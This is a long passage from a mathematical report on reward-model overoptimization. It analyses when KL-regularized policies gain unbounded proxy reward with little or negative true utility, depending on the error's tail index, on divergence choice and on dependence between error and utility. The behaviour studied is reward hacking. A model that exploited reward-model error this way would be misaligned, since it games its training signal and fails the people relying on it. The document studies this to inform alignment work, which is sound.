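Kwa and colleagues combine their theorems in Corollary 1. If utility is light-tailed, errors make the proxy reward heavy-tailed, and the KL divergence approaches zero, then expected proxy reward can go to infinity while expected utility approaches "a value no higher than the base policy". This is only an upper bound because their definition of a light tail concerns only the upper tail, which limits gains in utility but not losses.

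To limit losses, we apply the Gibbs formula to −V:

E0[V] − Eπ[V] ≤ (KL + ψ(−λ))/λ.

Now ψ(−λ) must be finite for some λ > 0, so V needs a light lower tail. *Central Limit Theorem for Two-Time-Scale Approximate Distributionally Robust RL* (2026) uses the formula in this direction to find how far an expected value can fall when the true model lies within a fixed divergence of an estimated one. If both tails of V are light, KL limits how far expected utility can rise or fall, and expected utility returns to its base value as KL goes to zero. If V is sub-Gaussian in both directions, expected utility stays within σ√(2 KL) of that value.

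If the lower tail of V is heavy, Theorem 1 applies to −V, and some policies have arbitrarily low expected utility at an arbitrarily small divergence. Such a policy may also have a high proxy reward. For example, let U be Pareto with α = 3 and minimum 1, and suppose V = −U for every output, so the error is X = 2U. No output has a utility above −1, so the upper tail of V is as light as possible. The policy in an earlier example raised P(U > 10⁷) to 10⁻⁵, which increased expected proxy reward by 150 at a divergence of 0.00036 nats. Here the same policy lowers expected true utility by 150.

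In this example, the mean of V doesn't return to its base value, which contradicts Theorem 2 as stated. The theorem must also assume that V has a light lower tail. Corollary 1 remains correct. The practical difference is large, because a policy that occasionally produces disastrous outputs does harm beyond the wasted training effort of a policy that achieves nothing.

### What the threshold policy gains

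The general bound allows for policies that seek out high V directly. The threshold policy selects outputs by U, so we can say more about it. The earlier formulas for its proxy gain also hold for V. Its true gain is therefore p − q times the difference between the mean of V above t and the mean at or below it, or equivalently

Eπ[V] − E0[V] = (p − q)(E0[V given U > t] − E0[V])/(1 − q).

The first factor is tiny, so the true gain can be large only if outputs above t have a very high average V. If V has a light tail, this can't happen, even without independence. Keeping only the outputs above t is a policy with p = 1 and KL divergence ln(1/q). So if V is sub-Gaussian, its mean above t is at most σ√(2 ln(1/q)) higher than its base mean. *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (2023) proves a similar bound for a mean conditioned on any event.

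With α = 3 and t = 1,000, q is 10⁻⁹ and the limit is 6.44σ. A normal V can come close to this limit. If the outputs above the threshold are exactly those with the highest true utility, their average true utility is 6.16σ above the base mean. But the policy produces outputs above the threshold with probability 0.004, so its true gain is at most 0.026σ. The general bound gives 0.34σ.

### The rate when error is independent

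If V and X are independent, outputs above a high threshold are barely better than average. Suppose X is Pareto with α = 3, V has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and an output scores above 1,000. Its true utility can hardly account for that score, so the error must be close to 1,000 or more. An output with V = 0 needs an error above 1,000, and one with V = 2 needs an error above 998. An error above 998 is only (1,000/998)³ ≈ 1.006 times as likely as one above 1,000. The ratio of outputs with V = 2 to outputs with V = 0 is therefore only 0.6% higher above the threshold than under the base policy.

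If the error X had a lighter tail, passing the threshold would be stronger evidence of high V. If X were exponential with mean 1, an output with V = 2 would be e² = 7.4 times as likely to pass any high threshold as one with V = 0. For a standard normal V, the average V above the threshold would stay about 1 higher than the base mean, however high the threshold. Kwa and colleagues prove in Theorem 6 that if X has a sufficiently light tail, lighter than every exponential, and V has no upper limit, the average V above t goes to infinity as t does.

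For a Pareto error, we can work out the rate here. An output with true utility v exceeds the threshold when X > t − v, so conditioning on U > t weights each value v by P(X > t − v). Dividing by P(X > t) gives the relative weight

P(X > t − v)/P(X > t) = (1 − v/t)^(−α) ≈ 1 + αv/t.

The mean of V above the threshold is the average of V times this weight, divided by the average weight:

E0[V given U > t] ≈ (E0[V] + αE0[V²]/t)/(1 + αE0[V]/t) ≈ E0[V] + α Var(V)/t.

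The last step keeps only terms of order 1/t, and E0[V²] − E0[V]² is the variance. Multiplying by the raised mass p gives

true gain ≈ pα Var(V)/t.

The expansion fails for values of V near t, but these don't affect the result. Their relative weight is at most (t/m)^α, which grows only as a power of t, while a light upper tail makes their probability fall exponentially. Negative values of V have relative weights between 0 and 1, so the lower tail needs only a finite variance. Independence also rules out the losses described above, because a higher V always makes it easier to pass the threshold. Outputs above t therefore can't be worse on average than outputs in general.

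For α = 3 and a standard normal V, the mean of V above the threshold t is approximately 0.3 at t = 10 and 0.03 at t = 100. A more exact calculation, using higher moments of V, gives 0.313 and 0.03001.

Kwa and colleagues start from the same ratio of tail probabilities in Theorem 5, their version of the 2023 threshold result. Their theorem covers all subexponential errors, for which the ratio has no simple formula, so they divide the possible values of V into four ranges and bound each one. In the range around zero, the tail of X is too flat to change the distribution of V. In the other three, V is either very negative, moderately large or close to t, and they show that none of these cases contributes in the limit. This proves that the mean of V above t returns to the base mean, but doesn't show how fast. (The rate above holds for a regularly varying tail only if its slowly varying factor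 is smooth enough. The limit doesn't need this.)

The table compares the three results for the policies with p = t^(−0.8) and α = 3, calculated here with σ = 1. In the last column, V is standard normal.

| t | Proxy gain | Largest true gain, any policy with the same KL | Largest true gain, threshold policy | True gain, threshold policy, V independent of X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10³ | 5.97 | 0.336 | 0.026 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ |
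| 10⁶ | 23.8 | 0.031 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.8 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 10⁹ | 94.6 | 0.0024 | 7.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.9 × 10⁻¹⁶ |

Under independence, the true gain at t = 10³ is about two millionths of the proxy gain. Dividing the two approximate formulas gives a ratio of (α − 1) Var(V)/t², so each thousandfold increase in the threshold makes the ratio a million times smaller. Almost all of the rise in expected proxy reward is a rise in expected error.

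## What changes with the tail index?

For every tail index α above 1, some policy gains as much expected proxy reward as we like at as small a KL divergence as we like. The index only changes how extreme that policy has to be. At 1 and below, the base policy's expected proxy reward may already be infinite, and then there is nothing to gain. (Here α is the index of U, which equals the index of the error X when the tails of V are much lighter.)

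### Below 1

Theorem 1 of Kwa and colleagues assumes that proxy reward has a finite mean under the base policy. When the tail index α is below 1, that mean is infinite. A policy that raises the probability of high-scoring outputs also has an infinite mean, so expected proxy reward doesn't distinguish it from the base policy, and its proxy gain would be infinity minus infinity, which is undefined.

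Expected proxy reward can differ greatly between a policy with an infinite expectation and one that cuts off the tail, even if the two policies are close. Suppose the proxy reward U under the base policy is Pareto with α = 0.5 and minimum 1. Its expectation is infinite, and it exceeds a million in 1 of every 1,000 outputs on average. A policy that never produces those outputs, and keeps the others in proportion, has a KL divergence of only 0.001 nats from the base policy, but its expected proxy reward is 1,000.

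The choice p = c/t also stops making sense. With α = 0.5 and t = 1,000,000, the base mass q is 0.001 but 1/t is 0.000001, so setting p = 1/t would make high scores rarer than under the base policy.

The bound on true gain for a light-tailed V survives, because it doesn't involve U.

### Exactly 1

At α = 1 the tail is L(x)/x, where L is slowly varying, and whether the mean is finite depends on L. For the plain Pareto distribution, L is constant and the mean is infinite because the area under 1/x grows like ln x. If L falls fast enough, the area under L(x)/x is finite, and so is the mean.

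This second case is easy to overlook. Deo (2025) remarks in a footnote to *EVT-Based Rate-Preserving Distributional Robustness for Tail Risk Functionals* that the mean is infinite whenever the index is 1 or less. Blanchet and Murthy (2016) similarly write in *On Distributionally Robust Extreme Value Analysis* that a distribution with a regularly varying tail has no finite moment of order equal to its index. Both statements hold for Pareto distributions but fail for some slowly varying factors.

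A counterexample is the tail

P(U > x) = e/(x ln² x) for x ≥ e,

where the constant e = 2.718... makes the probability 1 at the starting point. The area under this tail from t onwards is e/ln t, so the mean is e + e = 5.44. Dividing the area by the tail probability at t gives the average excess over t, which is t ln t. Outputs above t therefore have a mean of

t + t ln t.

With α above 1, the mean above t is a fixed multiple of t, but here the multiple grows like ln t. The policy moves a probability p of about c/t to outputs above t, which average about t ln t, so the proxy gain grows like c ln t. The log ratio of new to old probability is only 2 ln ln t + ln c − 1, and the KL divergence is close to (c/t)(2 ln ln t + ln c − 2), which goes to zero as t grows.

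The following values use c = 1 and the exact formulas.

| t | Proxy gain | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 10³ | 7.5 | 0.0019 |
| 10⁶ | 14.6 | 3.3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10⁹ | 21.6 | 4.1 × 10⁻⁹ |

Each thousandfold increase in the threshold adds about 7 to the gain. For a Pareto tail with α = 3, the gain from the same choice of p never exceeds 1.5.

### Every index above 1

When the tail index α is between 1 and 2, the proxy reward has a finite mean but infinite variance, so sample averages converge slowly. With α = 1.5, for example, the typical error of an average over n outputs shrinks like n^(−1/3), so halving it takes eight times as many outputs. When α is above 2, the variance is finite and the error shrinks at the usual rate of n^(−1/2), so halving it takes four times as many.

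The KL result holds for every finite α, even when the variance is finite. The argument needs ln(1/q) to be negligible compared with t, and for a Pareto tail ln(1/q) is α ln t. Changing α from 3 to 300 multiplies this by 100, but t still outgrows it.

The rates at which the gain grows and the divergence shrinks don't depend on α either. With p = t^(−0.8), the gain grows like t^0.2 and the divergence shrinks like t^(−0.8) ln t for every α above 1, and only the constants differ. At t = 1,000,000, the policy gains 23.8 with a divergence of 0.00047 nats when α = 3. When α = 20, the tail is much lighter, but the gain is only 30% smaller, at 16.7, and the divergence is about nine times larger, at 0.0042 nats.

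Results from the study of financial and natural extremes agree. Kruse and colleagues found distributions with an infinite mean in arbitrarily small KL neighbourhoods. Blanchet and Murthy find that the KL neighbourhood of an extreme value distribution with a power-law tail contains distributions whose chance of exceeding x falls no faster than a constant times 1/(ln x)³. Such a tail is heavier than any power law, and the result holds whatever the original tail index.

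The tail index affects how often the base policy exceeds a high threshold far more than it affects how often an optimized policy can. Suppose the threshold is a million and the optimized policy may diverge from the base policy by 0.01 nats. When α rises from 3 to 20, the base policy's probability of exceeding the threshold falls from 10⁻¹⁸ to 10⁻¹²⁰, or by 102 orders of magnitude. The highest probability the optimized policy can reach falls from 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ to 3.8 × 10⁻⁵, a factor of about eight.

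### What a larger index requires

To compare tail indices, we fix the proxy gain at 10 and the KL divergence at 0.01 nats, and take U to be Pareto with minimum 1. These two targets determine the threshold and the raised mass for each index. The table gives their values, which we calculated for this report by solving the exact formulas.

| α | Base mean of U | Threshold t | Raised mass p | Base mass q |
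|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 11 | 45 | 0.035 | 0.015 |
| 1.5 | 3 | 1,280 | 0.0026 | 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 2 | 4,510 | 0.0011 | 4.9 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 1.5 | 13,300 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.3 × 10⁻¹³ |
| 5 | 1.25 | 34,300 | 2.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.1 × 10⁻²³ |
| 10 | 1.11 | 93,800 | 9.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.9 × 10⁻⁵⁰ |
| 20 | 1.05 | 224,000 | 4.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁰⁷ |

With α = 1.1 the new policy is unremarkable, because it only needs to make outputs above the threshold 2.3 times as common. About one base output in 66 exceeds the threshold, and these outputs average about 500. With α = 3 the base policy exceeds the threshold about once in 2.3 trillion outputs, and the new policy about once in 2,000. With α = 20 the new policy exceeds it about once in 23,500 outputs, but the base policy does so too rarely for anyone ever to observe.

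The threshold grows roughly in proportion to α. To see why, write c for pt. Outputs above t average tα/(α − 1), so a gain of 10 requires c to be close to 10(α − 1)/α, which is 8 when α = 5 and 9.5 when α = 20. Setting the approximate KL formula equal to 0.01 and solving for t gives

t ≈ 100c((α − 1) ln t + ln c − 1).

The dominant term is (α − 1) ln t, and ln t changes little from row to row. Going from α = 5 to α = 20 makes α − 1 4.75 times larger, raises ln t from 10.4 to 12.3, and raises c slightly. Together these make the threshold 6.5 times higher. (Between α = 1.5 and α = 2, t grows much faster than α, because α − 1 doubles and c rises by about half. At α = 1.1 these approximations fail, because q is more than 40% of p.)

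The base mass above the threshold is q = t^(−α), so ln(1/q) grows roughly in proportion to α. Between α = 5 and α = 20, q falls from about 10⁻²³ to 10⁻¹⁰⁷, but ln(1/q) rises only from 52 to 246, a factor of less than five. Because KL divergence depends on q only through its logarithm, the policy can offset the fall in q by exceeding the threshold somewhat less often and scoring higher when it does.

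Part of the growth in t comes from asking for the same absolute gain from distributions of different widths. For a Pareto distribution with minimum 1, a gain of 10 is under 12 standard deviations when α = 3 but about 180 when α = 20, because the standard deviation is then only 0.055. However, t still grows if we ask for a gain of 10 standard deviations in both cases. Again at 0.01 nats, the required threshold is about 13,000 standard deviations when α = 3 and 163,000 when α = 20.

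The general bound on true gain doesn't depend on the index. If V is sub-Gaussian with scale σ, the bound is σ√(2 KL), or 0.14σ in every row. When V is independent of a Pareto error and has variance 1, the true gain is far smaller, roughly 10⁻⁷ with α = 3 and 4 × 10⁻⁹ with α = 20. A lighter tail doesn't make these policies more useful, because they then select fewer and more extreme outputs, whose scores carry even less information about V.

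### Where finite variance matters

There is another common measure of the distance between two policies for which α = 2 is a real dividing line. The chi-squared divergence is the base policy's average of the squared relative change in probability:

χ² = E0[(π/π0 − 1)²].

For the threshold policy it equals (p − q)²/(q(1 − q)). With p = c/t and q = t^(−α), this is close to

c² t^(α − 2).

As t grows, the χ² divergence goes to zero if the tail index α is below 2, approaches c² if α = 2, and grows without bound if α is above 2. For example, with c = 1, raising t from 1,000 to 1,000,000 reduces the χ² divergence from 0.030 to 0.0010 when α = 1.5. When α = 3, the same change in t increases it from 1,000 to 1,000,000. The KL divergence falls in both cases.

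The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality limits the proxy gain of any policy to √(χ² Var0(U)), where Var0 is the variance under the base policy, so a small chi-squared divergence means a small gain when the variance is finite. With α = 3 the variance is 0.75, and a gain of 10 requires a chi-squared divergence of at least 133, although 0.01 nats of KL is enough for the same gain. At α = 2, the variance of a Pareto reward is infinite and the inequality gives no bound. The threshold policies level off there, but a policy that weights outputs by a slowly increasing capped reward can still achieve unbounded gain with vanishing chi-squared divergence.

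Rényi divergences connect KL divergence and χ². For r above 1, the Rényi divergence of order r is the logarithm of the mean r-th power of the probability ratio under the base policy, divided by r − 1. Order 2 is ln(1 + χ²), and KL divergence is the limit as r falls to 1. For the policies with p = c/t, the dividing line is at α = r/(r − 1), which is 1.5 for order 3, 2 for order 2 and 11 for order 1.1. The line moves to infinity as r approaches 1, which is why no finite tail index is safe under KL divergence.

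Blanchet and Murthy find the same threshold by studying the heaviest tails allowed within a Rényi-divergence neighbourhood. For order r, the worst-case tail index is (r − 1)/r times the original, so order 2 halves it and leaves it above 1 only if the original was above 2. Zhang and colleagues propose replacing KL with Rényi divergence in RLHF, but their guarantee on expected reward covers only tails that fall at least as fast as e^(−x^θ) for some θ > 0, up to scale. This excludes every power law, including those with α above 2, for which order 2 would work.

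### Why samples hardly distinguish a large index from a light tail

If Pareto tails with α = 3 and α = 20 are both unsafe while an exponential tail is safe, it would be useful to know which kind of tail a reward has. This is hard to determine from data when α is large.

Consider only the outputs above some cutoff, and measure how far each exceeds it. If the tail is Pareto and we choose the unit of measurement to be the cutoff divided by α, the chance that the excess is more than y is

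(1 + y/α)^(−α).

As α grows, this tends to e^(−y), the tail of an exponential distribution with mean 1. The two differ noticeably only when y² is comparable to α or larger, and a sample contains few excesses that large.

Among 1,000 excesses from an exponential distribution, we expect one to be more than 6.9 times the mean. Under a Pareto tail with α = 3, we expect 11, which is hard to miss. With α = 20 we expect only two, and seeing two such values instead of one is weak evidence that the tail is Pareto rather than exponential.

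By standard large-sample theory, a maximum-likelihood estimate of 1/α from n excesses has a standard error near 1/√n when α is large. Distinguishing 1/α from zero by two standard errors therefore takes about 4α² excesses, or 400 for α = 10 and 1,600 for α = 20. Only outputs in the tail provide excesses, so if the power law holds only for the highest-scoring 1% of outputs, an index of 20 requires about 160,000 outputs.

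The standard tests can be weak when samples are smaller. *Methods to distinguish between polynomial and exponential tails* (2011) applies eight tests of exponentiality to simulated samples from Student's t-distribution, whose tail index equals its degrees of freedom. With 500 values and 2 degrees of freedom, every test rejects the exponential at least 97% of the time. With 4 degrees of freedom, the rejection rates are between 23% and 48%. They rise again for larger indices, reaching 71% to 99% with 10 degrees of freedom. At that point the tests may be rejecting the exponential because the sample looks too light-tailed, and they probably aren't detecting the heavy tail. A Student distribution with 10 degrees of freedom looks nearly normal over most of its range, and a normal distribution has a lighter tail than an exponential one.

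*New statistic for financial return distributions* cites tests suggesting that the power-law exponent of financial returns isn't stable across the tail in datasets of about 20,000 values. It proposes asking which part of a tail resembles a power law, instead of judging the whole tail at once. Telling a power law from a lognormal tail is also difficult. In simulations, *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (2007) finds that choosing the better-fitting of the two gives many wrong answers at moderate sample sizes. Allowing "undecided" as an answer cuts the errors to a few in a thousand. Confusing the two doesn't matter for Theorem 1, because both tails are heavy.

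The Hill estimator, a common way to measure a tail index, can also make a light tail look like a Pareto tail. It averages ln(U/u) over the sample values above a cutoff u, and for a Pareto tail this average estimates 1/α. Kwa and colleagues applied it to the scores that a reward model gave to 30,000 random token sequences, and got about 0.20 at the higher values, with fluctuations lower down. If the tail were Pareto, 0.20 would mean α = 5. They correctly judged the result consistent with a light tail. In a calculation for this report, using a large sample from an exponential distribution starting at zero, the estimator averages 0.18 on the highest 1% of values and 0.21 on the highest 2%. For a light-tailed distribution, the estimates stay positive and drift slowly towards zero as the cutoff rises, so over a limited range they are easy to mistake for a stable index.

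More data would improve the estimate of the index, but the policies in the table depend on values far outside any sample. In a million outputs from a Pareto distribution with minimum 1, the largest value is typically around 100 if α = 3 and around 2 if α = 20. The corresponding thresholds are 13,300 and 224,000. A tail could follow a power law throughout the observed range and then drop off exponentially, or the reverse. Blanchet and Murthy make the same point about estimating floods and losses larger than any on record, where the assumptions behind the extrapolation are difficult or impossible to verify.

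The Pareto and exponential candidates differ greatly beyond the range of the sample. In the example with α = 20, 1,000 observations gave two large excesses instead of one. If a policy raises the probability of an excess above 2,000 to 1 in 2,000, the proxy gain is about 1 under either distribution, but the KL divergence is 0.042 nats if the tail is Pareto and 0.996 nats if it is exponential.

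## What if true utility is heavy-tailed itself, or depends on the error?

For large t, the base mass q is negligible, and the exact formula for the threshold policy's true gain with p = c/t reduces to

true gain ≈ (c/t)(E0[V given U > t] − E0[V]).

So the gain vanishes whenever the average V above the threshold grows more slowly than the threshold, however V and X are related. This condition always holds if U has a power-law tail and both tails of V are light, but it can fail if V has a heavy tail.

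### Two power-law tails

Let V and X be independent Pareto variables with minimum 1. The error X has tail index α, as before, and V has its own upper tail index a. Both indices are above 1, so both means are finite. When the sum of two such variables exceeds a high threshold, it is nearly always because one of them is huge and the other is ordinary. Therefore

P(U > t) ≈ t^(−α) + t^(−a).

Suppose first that a is larger than α, so V has the lighter tail. Among outputs above t, the fraction that got there through V is about t^(−a)/t^(−α) = t^(α−a). These outputs have an average V of about ta/(a − 1), so they raise the mean of V above t by about t^(1+α−a) a/(a − 1). Multiplying by c/t gives

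true gain ≈ c t^(α−a) a/(a − 1),

which goes to zero. The outputs that passed the threshold through X also have a slightly raised V, which adds the term cα Var(V)/t² from the independent case above. This second term is the larger one once a exceeds α + 2, so the true gain shrinks like t^(α−a) up to that point and like t^(−2) beyond it.

If a = α and V and X have the same minimum, a huge proxy reward is equally likely to come from either one. The proxy gain still tends to cα/(α − 1), and half of it is true gain. If the minimums m_V and m_X differ, the true share is m_V^α/(m_V^α + m_X^α). For example, when α = 3, doubling the minimum of V from equality raises the true share from 1/2 to 8/9.

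If a is smaller than α, the proxy reward U has tail index a, the true gain tends to ca/(a − 1), and the rise in expected error tends to zero.

The table shows all three cases for α = 3 and c = 1, calculated here from expansions of the exact integrals. The proxy gain is about 2 in the first row and 1.5 in the others. The KL divergence is at most 0.013 nats at t = 10³ and 0.00003 nats at t = 10⁶.

| Index a of V | Base mean of V | Mean of V above 10³ | Mean of V above 10⁶ | True gain, t = 10³ | True gain, t = 10⁶ |
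|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1,995 | 2,000,000 | 1.99 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 750 | 750,000 | 0.748 | 0.750 |
| 3.5 | 1.4 | 44.3 | 1,400 | 0.043 | 0.0014 |
| 4 | 1.33 | 2.67 | 2.67 | 0.0013 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 5 | 1.25 | 1.252 | 1.250 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.6 × 10⁻¹² |
| 6 | 1.2 | 1.200 | 1.200 | 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.8 × 10⁻¹³ |

These policies have a bounded proxy gain. Choosing p = (ln t)/t instead makes the proxy gain grow like ln t while the KL divergence still goes to zero. This choice also multiplies the true gain by ln t, but the true gain still vanishes for every a above α, because any negative power of t shrinks faster than ln t grows.

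### Other policies at the same KL divergence

When V is light-tailed, the Gibbs inequality bounds the true gain of every policy with a small KL divergence. If V has a heavy upper tail, that bound is infinite, so the results in the table apply only to policies that select by U.

Theorem 1 now applies to V itself. In the row with a = 4, the threshold policies gain almost nothing, but a policy with its threshold on V could raise P(V > 10⁷) from 10⁻²⁸ to 10⁻⁵. Its true gain would be 133 at a KL divergence of 0.00052 nats. The training process can't observe V, so it has no direct way to find this policy, but the KL divergence doesn't rule it out.

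Kwa gave much the same answer when a reader asked online where expected utility ends up if both utility and error are heavy-tailed. He replied that it could end up anywhere, because KL divergence hardly restricts the mean of a heavy-tailed variable. Either utility or error could go to infinity while the other stays finite, or both could go to infinity. To predict the outcome, we need to know how V and X are jointly distributed and how the optimizer chooses among policies.

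### Why conditioning needs a larger gap

The 2023 threshold result, Theorem 5 of Kwa and colleagues, assumes that V and X are independent and models optimization as conditioning on a high U. Mean V returns to its base value if V's tail is lighter than X's by more than one power of t. For power laws, this condition is a > α + 1, whereas the KL construction only needs a > α.

In the proof, the hardest range of V to control is near t and above, where V passes the threshold with little or no help from the error. Such outputs are rare, but each has a V of at least roughly t, so t P(V > t) must be negligible compared with P(X > t) for their effect on the mean to disappear. The factor of t accounts for the extra power. Under the KL construction, the new policy produces outputs above the threshold only about c/t of the time, which cancels that factor.

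The row with a = 3.5 lies between the two conditions. Conditioning on U > 10⁶ raises mean V from 1.4 to 1,400, but the KL policy with the same threshold has a true gain of only 0.0014. Conditioning also requires about 41 nats of KL divergence, far more than the KL policy does. At a = α + 1 exactly, the mean of V above the threshold levels off above its base value. In the table it settles at 2.67, twice the base mean.

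If p = t^(−s), with s between 0 and 1, the contribution of very large V to the true gain is proportional to t^(1−s+α−a), which vanishes only if the gap a − α is larger than 1 − s. Conditioning corresponds to s = 0 and requires a gap above 1. The choice p = t^(−0.8), which earlier made the proxy gain unbounded, requires a gap above 0.2. With α = 3 and a = 3.1, the gap is only 0.1, so the true gain of those policies is also unbounded, though it grows like t^0.1 while the proxy gain grows like t^0.2.

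El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also study selection instead of KL divergence. They keep the options whose measure, the sum of the true goal and an error, exceeds a threshold, and ask how the goal changes as the threshold rises. For two independent power laws, they find the same regimes. The mean goal grows in proportion to the threshold if a is below α, grows more slowly if a is between α and α + 1, and returns to its base value if a is above α + 1. For a goal spread uniformly between 0 and 1, their expansion of the mean goal above a threshold t is 1/2 + α/(12t). This agrees with the α Var(V)/t term, since the goal's variance is 1/12.

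El-Mhamdi and Hoang also show that the measure and the goal can become negatively correlated among the selected options. If an option with goal g passes the threshold t, its error must be at least t − g, and under a power law it exceeds that minimum by (t − g)/(α − 1) on average. A better option therefore needs a smaller error and tends to exceed the threshold by less. They call this a "strong" Goodhart's law, in which further optimization harms the goal. But as long as goal and error are independent, the mean goal rises to a peak and then falls back towards its base value, without dropping below it.

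### When the error falls on bad outputs

Without independence, true utility can drop below its base value. The simplest dependent case is V = θX, where V is the true utility, X is the error, and θ is a constant above −1. The proxy reward is then U = (1 + θ)X, and for every policy with a finite expected reward, the true gain is θ/(1 + θ) times the proxy gain. If θ = 1, half of any improvement in the proxy reward is an improvement in true utility.

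If θ = −1/2, then V = −X/2 and U = X/2, so true utility falls by as much as proxy reward rises. This is the earlier example V = −U, written in terms of the error. With p = t^(−0.8), the loss in true utility grows without limit while the KL divergence goes to zero.

The same failure can occur when the proxy is positively correlated with true utility, rather than perfectly anticorrelated. Let W be a standard normal variable independent of X, and let X be Pareto with α = 3 and minimum 1. Set V = W − X/2, which makes U = W + X/2. The correlation between U and V under the base policy is 0.68, because W accounts for most of the variation in both. But high values of U come almost entirely from X. With p = c/t, the proxy gain tends to 1.5c and the true gain to −1.5c, just as they do without W.

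Both examples rely on the heavy lower tail of V. If both tails of V are light, the Gibbs inequality rules out such losses when the KL divergence is small, but there is no such guarantee under selection.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang demonstrate this with an example in which selection drives the mean goal to minus infinity. The goal G is never positive, and −G is exponential with mean 1. At every value of G, the error has mean zero and the same variance, but its tail index is 3 + 1/(1 − G). The index is 4 for the best options and approaches 3 for the worst, so the largest errors fall disproportionately on bad options. Options near G = −9 are about 8,100 times rarer than options near G = 0, but an error a million times the typical scale is roughly 250,000 times as likely among them, so a strict enough threshold selects mostly bad options.

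The mean goal falls extremely slowly. They prove that it declines at least on the order of √(ln t), and a calculation here suggests that this is also the true rate. At a threshold a million times the scale of the error, the mean goal has fallen only from −1 to about −3.4. Along the policies with p = c/t, the loss is this decline times c/t, which goes to zero as t grows. So the infinite harm in their example requires the KL divergence to go to infinity too.

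The same paper includes a small simulation of a less contrived kind of dependence. A recommendation algorithm repeatedly adjusts what it shows a user, and the measure underestimates how much exposure changes the user's tastes. El-Mhamdi and Hoang drew 100,000 random settings of the algorithm and found a correlation of 0.8 between the measure and the goal. But the setting that scored highest on the measure scored only 986 on the goal, while the best available setting scored 56,539. They don't regard the simulation as compelling evidence about real systems.

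### The form of the dependence matters

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the independence assumption in two specific models, again using selection by threshold rather than KL divergence.

In the first, the goal and the error are jointly normal. If their variances are v_G and v_X and their covariance is k, the mean goal above a high threshold t is approximately

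t (v_G + k)/(v_G + v_X + 2k).

Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that the goal has a larger variance than the error, which makes the coefficient positive, so the goal rises without limit. They conclude that dependence doesn't change the nature of the effect when both tails are light. Without the variance assumption, however, the coefficient can be negative. If the goal has variance 1, the error has variance 4 and their covariance is −1.5, the coefficient is −0.25. Stricter selection then lowers the mean goal without limit, even though both tails are light.

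In the second model, the goal is exponential with mean 1, and the error is Pareto with index α and minimum η. A large error is likely only when the goal is small. The mean goal above a threshold t is approximately (η/t)^α, so it falls towards zero, the worst possible value, as t grows. It falls faster when the error has a lighter tail (larger α). At t = 10η, the mean goal is about 0.03 if α = 1.5 and 0.001 if α = 3.

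The cause is how the model couples the two variables. An error of size x typically requires a goal of about (η/x)^α, which is smaller when α is larger. A different coupling could produce the opposite ranking for the same two distributions, so we can infer little from this result about lighter tails in general. Majka and El-Mhamdi also conclude that the coupling matters. At small KL divergence, optimization again does little harm in this model. With p = c/t, the policy loses nearly all of the goal on a fraction c/t of its outputs, so the total loss is about c/t.

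Independence can't be replaced with the milder condition that the error is light-tailed and has mean zero at every value of true utility V. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in a footnote. In it, V is standard normal, and the error is normal with mean zero and variance 4 when V is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise.

If the error had the same distribution at every V, conditioning on U > 100 would raise mean V to about 20, and higher thresholds would raise it further. In the counterexample, mean V rises only to 0.96, because making the proxy perfectly accurate on the best and worst outputs removes nearly all the benefit of selection. An output with V above 1 has no error, so it passes only if V is above 100. An output of middling quality needs a very large error to pass, but that is far more likely than a V above 100.

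The footnote gives the limit of mean V as 0, but it should be 1. Among outputs with V between −1 and 1, conditioning on passing the threshold multiplies the relative probability of each value v by approximately e^(tv/4), which concentrates the distribution at v = 1 as t grows. The example still makes its point, because the mean stays bounded either way.

### Heavy tails or dependence?

Gao, Schulman and Hilton reported in *Scaling laws for reward model overoptimization* (2023) that optimizing against a learned reward model for too long reduces true utility. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined appeared light-tailed, and by their Theorem 4, light-tailed, independent error shouldn't cause such a decline. They therefore concluded that error and utility are probably dependent. Optimizing a policy toward high error may produce text with features that the reward model scores highly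 but people dislike.

This inference is plausible but indirect, because they tested different reward models from those in the 2023 paper. They acknowledge in a footnote that the earlier models may have had heavy-tailed errors, or that a better search might find heavy tails in the open models too.

How far mean V falls could help separate the two explanations. If V and X are independent and the policy favours outputs with higher U, mean V can't fall below its base value, whatever the tails. A decline from a peak to no lower than that value is therefore compatible with independent, heavy-tailed error. If the model ends up worse than the base policy, that suggests V and X are dependent, unless training did something other than favour high scores.

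Several readers of the original 2023 posts thought dependence was the more likely cause of failure. One gave the example of smiling faces, which ordinarily indicate happy people but would indicate nothing in a world full of inanimate copies of human faces. Independent noise is a poor model of a proxy that is good in the circumstances people chose it for and worthless elsewhere. Thomas and Kwa agreed that independence is unrealistic, but thought it might be approximately right for some errors. For instance, an output that tricks a rater into typing an enormous number need not be especially good or bad in other respects.

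The objection convincingly explains the failures observed so far, which occur as the KL divergence grows. It also undermines Theorem 5 and the very small true gains calculated under independence. It is much weaker against the main result, which requires V to have light tails but does not require it to be independent of X.

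## Which limit is taken first, and does it matter?

The order matters when the threshold t, the raised mass p, the KL divergence and expected proxy reward all go to their limits. One order gives unbounded proxy reward at vanishing KL, another gives unbounded proxy reward at unbounded KL, and a third gives no proxy gain. The third is the one that strictly applies to any reward with a largest possible value, but it is weak protection if that value is very large.

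### The jump at zero

Let R(ε) be the highest expected proxy reward among policies whose KL divergence from the base policy is at most ε (or the supremum, if no policy attains it). When proxy reward is heavy-tailed with a finite mean, Theorem 1 of Kwa and colleagues is equivalent to

R(0) = E0[U], but R(ε) = ∞ for every ε > 0.

Only the base policy has zero divergence, so R(0) is the base mean. R is infinite at any positive budget, however small. The claim in the paper's conclusion that policies with very high proxy reward exist "even with zero KL divergence" is therefore slightly loose, since the divergence must be positive, though it can be arbitrarily small.

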